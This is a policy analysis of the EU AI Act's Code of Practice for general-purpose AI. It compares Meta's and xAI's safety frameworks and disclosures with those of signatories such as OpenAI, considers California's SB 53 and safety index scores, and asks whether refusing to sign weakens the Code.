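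Martino Lena argues that the Code specifies where a company must disclose something but largely lets the company decide what is relevant, so the Code may not be a strict standard in practice. For example, when OpenAI tested the abilities of its GPT-6 Astra model, it counted refusals as successes, assuming that the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but OpenAI chose the method itself. Comparing Meta's documents with the Code would show whether Meta has justified its risk limits, but not whether those limits are right.

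Signatories can also depart from parts of the Code. The European Commission's text of the safety chapter lets them replace a listed security measure with another that achieves the same objective if they justify the change in the model report, which is in effect a small gap analysis. The chapter's introduction also encourages alternative methods that are more efficient and at least as safe. If the AI Office accepts substitutes from OpenAI, it would find it hard to refuse equally good ones from Meta.

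No public decision has yet accepted or rejected a company's alternative to the Code by comparing the two. The evidence for this kind of influence so far is the Commission's stated policy and any signs of that policy in company documents.

### The benefits of signing

When the Commission confirmed the Code in August 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. Some people thought these benefits put pressure on developers to sign. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, William Fry lawyers Barry Scannell and Leo Moore questioned how voluntary the Code was, since signatories that fell short would get help instead of penalties. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

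The benefits attracted companies that had doubts. Google signed but expressed concern about how the EU's rules would affect innovation, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. The Commission's list of signatories has since shrunk from about 26 companies to 22, counting xAI, but still includes Google, Amazon, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Mistral.

The benefits of signing have not persuaded Meta to sign the Code, or xAI to sign the two chapters it rejected. One reason may be that the clearest benefit, the first-year promise of good faith, has expired, and a smaller fine matters little to a company that may never be fined. Meta also has the lawyers to make its own case that it complies. It would find signing embarrassing after declaring in public that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

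Enforcement so far hasn't made signing look more attractive, since the only two companies publicly known to have received formal questions both signed the full Code.

### Passages that Meta's framework shares with the Code

xAI cites the safety chapter in its June 2026 framework, so its debt to the Code is clear. Meta does not mention the Code, and the evidence has to come from its wording. The Code came out in July 2025, and Meta dated the second version of its framework 7 April 2026.

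| Subject | Code's safety chapter | Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|
| When to review the framework | On "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy or the company's adherence "has been or will be materially undermined", or every 12 months, "whichever is sooner" | On "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy or Meta's adherence "has been materially undermined", or at least every twelve months, "whichever is sooner" |
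| What the review covers | Adequacy, given how the company develops, releases and uses models now and over the next 12 months; adherence | Adequacy, given how Meta develops, deploys and uses models now and "for the next 12 months"; adherence |
| Resources for the people managing risk | Human, financial, access to information and knowledge, computational | "human, financial, and computational resources" |
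| Meaning of loss of control | Humans can no longer reliably "direct, modify, or shut down" a model | Humans can no longer "direct, modify, contain, or shut down" AI systems |
| When to update a model's report | When something has "materially undermined" the case for accepting its risks, such as a serious incident, new tools or changed "affordances" | When a change "materially alters" the risk assessment, such as a major incident or "more affordances" |

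The review clause is by far the closest match. Two lawyers working separately would be much less likely to choose the same two questions, trigger, deadline and 12-month outlook, though they could easily both use an ordinary legal phrase like "whichever is sooner". Meta also describes what happens "after a Framework assessment", which is the Code's name for this review, without having introduced the term in that section.

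Meta left out some of the clause's requirements. A signatory must give reasons for any lapses and draw up a plan if more are likely, whereas Meta promises only that its updates will "cover" adherence.

The list of resources is weaker evidence of the Code's influence. Meta names three of the Code's four kinds of resources in the same order, but a company could write that list without drawing on the Code. However, Meta also promises enough resources for "state-of-the-art" risk assessment, an expression the Code uses throughout.

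Meta's triggers for updating a report are even weaker evidence of the Code's influence. Any sensible company would reconsider a model's risks after a major incident, and "affordances", meaning what a model's surroundings allow it to do, is a common term in AI safety. Meta's rule is also looser than the Code's. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the new report before the change reaches the market, and must normally update the report on its most capable models every six months. Meta promises to update its reports "promptly" but sets no regular interval.

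A less obvious parallel is that Meta looks for new risks in much the same sources that signatories have to use. It draws on literature reviews, user feedback, "official release", serious incidents and near misses. Signatories' sources include public releases from the AI Office, which would explain Meta's odd phrase "official release". The similarity could be a coincidence, because safety engineers in many industries study near misses.

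### California, Seoul and other explanations

The main rival explanation is SB 53, California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework, including for models they use internally, and violations carry fines of up to $1 million (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*). The law applies directly to Meta, which is based in California.

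Several parts of Meta's framework fit SB 53 better than the Code:

- **Compute threshold.** Meta uses California's figure of 10^26 operations, not the EU's.
- **Whistleblowers.** Meta's staff can report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", which is the wording of SB 53. The Code also discourages retaliation, but in different words.
- **Internal use.** Meta's promise to give authorities a summary of the risks from internal use fits a law that explicitly covers such use.
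- **Incidents.** Meta refers to "critical incidents". California's term is "critical safety incidents", while the EU's is "serious incidents".

SB 53 could also explain why Meta promises to review its framework every year, but not the rest of the review clause. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both California and the Code, and counts the 12 months for its yearly assessment from the dates when both sets of rules took effect. But it attributes one part, fixing any failure to follow the framework, to the Code alone. The introduction to Meta's framework separately promises a review "at least annually" and doesn't mention adherence. The simplest reading is that Meta wrote this sentence for California and the longer clause for Europe, though careless editing could also have produced the repetition.

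Meta can't have taken the clause from OpenAI's document, because OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May, seven weeks after Meta published its own. Although Meta refused the Code and OpenAI signed it, Meta is closer to the Code's text in one respect, because OpenAI's public version of the review leaves out the 12-month outlook.

Meta has a framework because of the Seoul commitments. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including Meta and xAI promised to publish one. Meta published its first version in February 2025, five months before the final Code. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve companies that had published frameworks by late 2025.

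Companies may also have influenced the Code. Its drafters consulted developers over several rounds, and *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025), released the same month as the Code, matched existing company practices to its safety measures. A developer following a practice that is also in the Code is therefore weak evidence that the Code influenced it. For example, Meta has promised to publish a model spec, a description of how its models should behave. The Code requires one in the model report, but OpenAI already had a public one.

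A September 2026 accord with the US government, which Meta and SpaceX joined, calls for outside auditors. The accord came five months after Meta's framework, so it can't explain the framework's wording, but it could affect later versions. If Meta or xAI hires an auditor next year, that alone won't be evidence that the Code persuaded them.

The review clause is therefore the only feature with no plausible source other than the Code. The definition of loss of control and the list of resources probably come from the Code too, but either could have another source.

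The clause doesn't show why Meta borrowed it. Meta may have been preparing for a gap analysis, where using the Code's words makes it easy to show that a measure matches. In that case, the Code influenced Meta because the AI Office measures compliance against it. Or someone at Meta may have liked the wording. Either way, the borrowed parts, such as a yearly review, take little work compared with testing for harmful manipulation or giving outside researchers free access to its models. Meta has not adopted those two measures.

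### Do signatories have better documents?

If the Code improved safety documents, one would expect signatories to score higher than other developers. Two studies compare enough companies to check.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. The researchers supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

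The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Both had signed the whole Code, so signing alone is a poor guide to a company's score. A company that combined the best practices in the group would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

The study scores what companies promise, which may differ from what they do. It also appeared in December 2025, before Meta and xAI published their current frameworks and only a few months after companies began to sign the Code, so signatories may have improved since.

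The second study, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), is newer but broader. Its reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks, governance and current harms. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Meta came fourth. MITSMR Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* gives 0.65 for xAI and 0.47 for DeepSeek, both failing grades. Mistral, a full signatory, came last.

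Full signatories therefore took the first three places and the last. Their average rank was 3.75, against 5.75 for the four companies that had signed nothing (Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek). This comparison covers only eight companies, and the difference probably arose mostly because companies that already did most of what the Code requires were more willing to sign, since they gave up little by doing so. OpenAI, for example, has had a safety framework since 2023.

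Changes over time are more informative, because they compare each company with itself. Since the previous edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If signing the safety chapter led to better practice, one would expect the opposite. The reviewers may not have counted xAI's new framework, because it took effect only on 30 June and the index came out in July, but xAI had signed the chapter almost a year earlier.

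The index also gives a reason to doubt that the Code prevents backsliding. Its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). All but Meta signed the full Code. The Code bars signatories from proceeding when risks are unacceptable, but it lets them define which risks are acceptable.

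### What OpenAI publishes that Meta does not

The clearest difference between OpenAI and Meta is that OpenAI explains in public how its documents relate to the law. OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary that the Code calls for. In it, OpenAI:

- names its Irish subsidiary as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU, and that company's board as responsible for overseeing the risks;
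- covers all four of the Code's main risks, including harmful manipulation;
- promises to consider every six months whether the report on its most capable models needs an update;
- says it will write a plan to correct any failure to follow the framework.

Meta could publish something similar in a few pages without signing the Code. Outsiders would then have to guess much less when comparing Meta's framework with Article 55.

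OpenAI's document sets out three levels of risk each for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical and biological weapons, but none for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. That may be right, but the Code requires measurable levels for this risk too. The AI Office may have a fuller version of the document. On the public evidence, OpenAI differs from Meta on manipulation mainly by acknowledging the risk and giving a reason for not testing much.

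OpenAI also does not publish numerical limits in this framework. For example, its second level for cyberattacks is "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". Meta's rule of 75% on simple hacking exercises is easier for an outsider to check.

In July 2026, two days before enforcement began, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) described how the company's practices correspond to the Code. Many of these practices are older than the Code, including safety testing, reports on new models and a network of outside testers. Only the Frontier Governance Framework is clearly a response to the new laws. The account is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can match its practices to the Code, but it does little to show that the Code changed them.

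A developer's stated adherence to the Code also doesn't guarantee that it will follow the Code when an incident occurs. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had not sent the AI Office a formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems". The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it, so this may not be a breach. The Code sets fixed deadlines, but they evidently hadn't resolved that uncertainty.

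### Developers that never signed and said little

Meta's refusal to sign the Code made news because Meta announced it. NVIDIA, ByteDance and DeepSeek aren't on the Commission's list of signatories either, but have drawn far less attention. They are in the same legal position as Meta for any model they place on the EU market.

Their training data summaries are the easiest documents to compare. The AI Accountability Lab gives the summaries for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 models a B for transparency and a C+ for usefulness, better grades than it has given any summary from OpenAI or Anthropic. The summary for ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro gets the same grades as the one for Meta's Muse Spark, and DeepSeek's gets slightly lower grades.

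In early August, the Lab knew of only one summary from a Chinese developer. It now also lists summaries from ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Some of these may have been online earlier without the Lab noticing, but the timing suggests that the threat of fines had an effect. The Code doesn't cover these summaries, so it can't explain why they were published.

There is no comparable sign that the safety chapter has influenced these companies, and DeepSeek's failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's index offers no evidence that it has. Meta may be unusual among companies that signed no part of the Code in borrowing from the chapter, perhaps because it already had a framework to revise and a new one to publish the day before a major launch.

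### Does refusal weaken the Code?

One view is that the Code does influence developers that did not sign it. Meta has stayed out for sixteen months with no publicly known negative consequences. A signatory that finds a measure too expensive could reject the whole Code, as Meta has, or keep only the chapter it prefers, as xAI has. The pressure to do so will grow when the Commission revises the Code and signatories must decide whether to sign the new version. The Commission may have to choose between making the Code stricter and keeping its signatories.

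Refusing to sign the Code also makes developers harder to compare. Stelling and colleagues found that phrases like "as appropriate" already make it difficult to tell whether a company has kept its promises. The Code at least gives signatories a common list of things to report, whereas a company that hasn't signed can choose its own, leaving the small AI Office to work through the differences.

The opposing view is based on the law. The EU's legislature passed the Act, which lets companies comply by means other than the Code. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the legislature never voted on its measures. If the AI Office treated every departure from the Code as a breach, it would be enforcing rules that lawmakers hadn't passed, and Meta would have a strong case at the Court of Justice. A workable alternative to the Code is also the Commission's best answer to the American complaint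 that it forces companies to sign.

A practical argument for letting developers choose what to sign is that xAI might well have signed nothing if it had had to accept all three chapters. The option to refuse probably also helped the drafters, because companies that disliked the Code would have fought much harder to weaken it if it had bound every developer.

The legal argument is the stronger of the two, but it only shows that Meta must be free to refuse to sign. Its alternative to the Code could still be public. Anyone can look up what OpenAI agreed to by signing, but not what Meta offered instead. Publishing a short version of each non-signatory's gap analysis would remove much of the disadvantage without forcing anyone to sign, though for now the companies would have to publish it themselves.

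None of the largest signatories has withdrawn from the Code, despite fears that Meta's refusal to sign would lead others to leave. The first revision will be a harder test of their commitment, and is due by the middle of 2027 if the Commission keeps to its two-year schedule.
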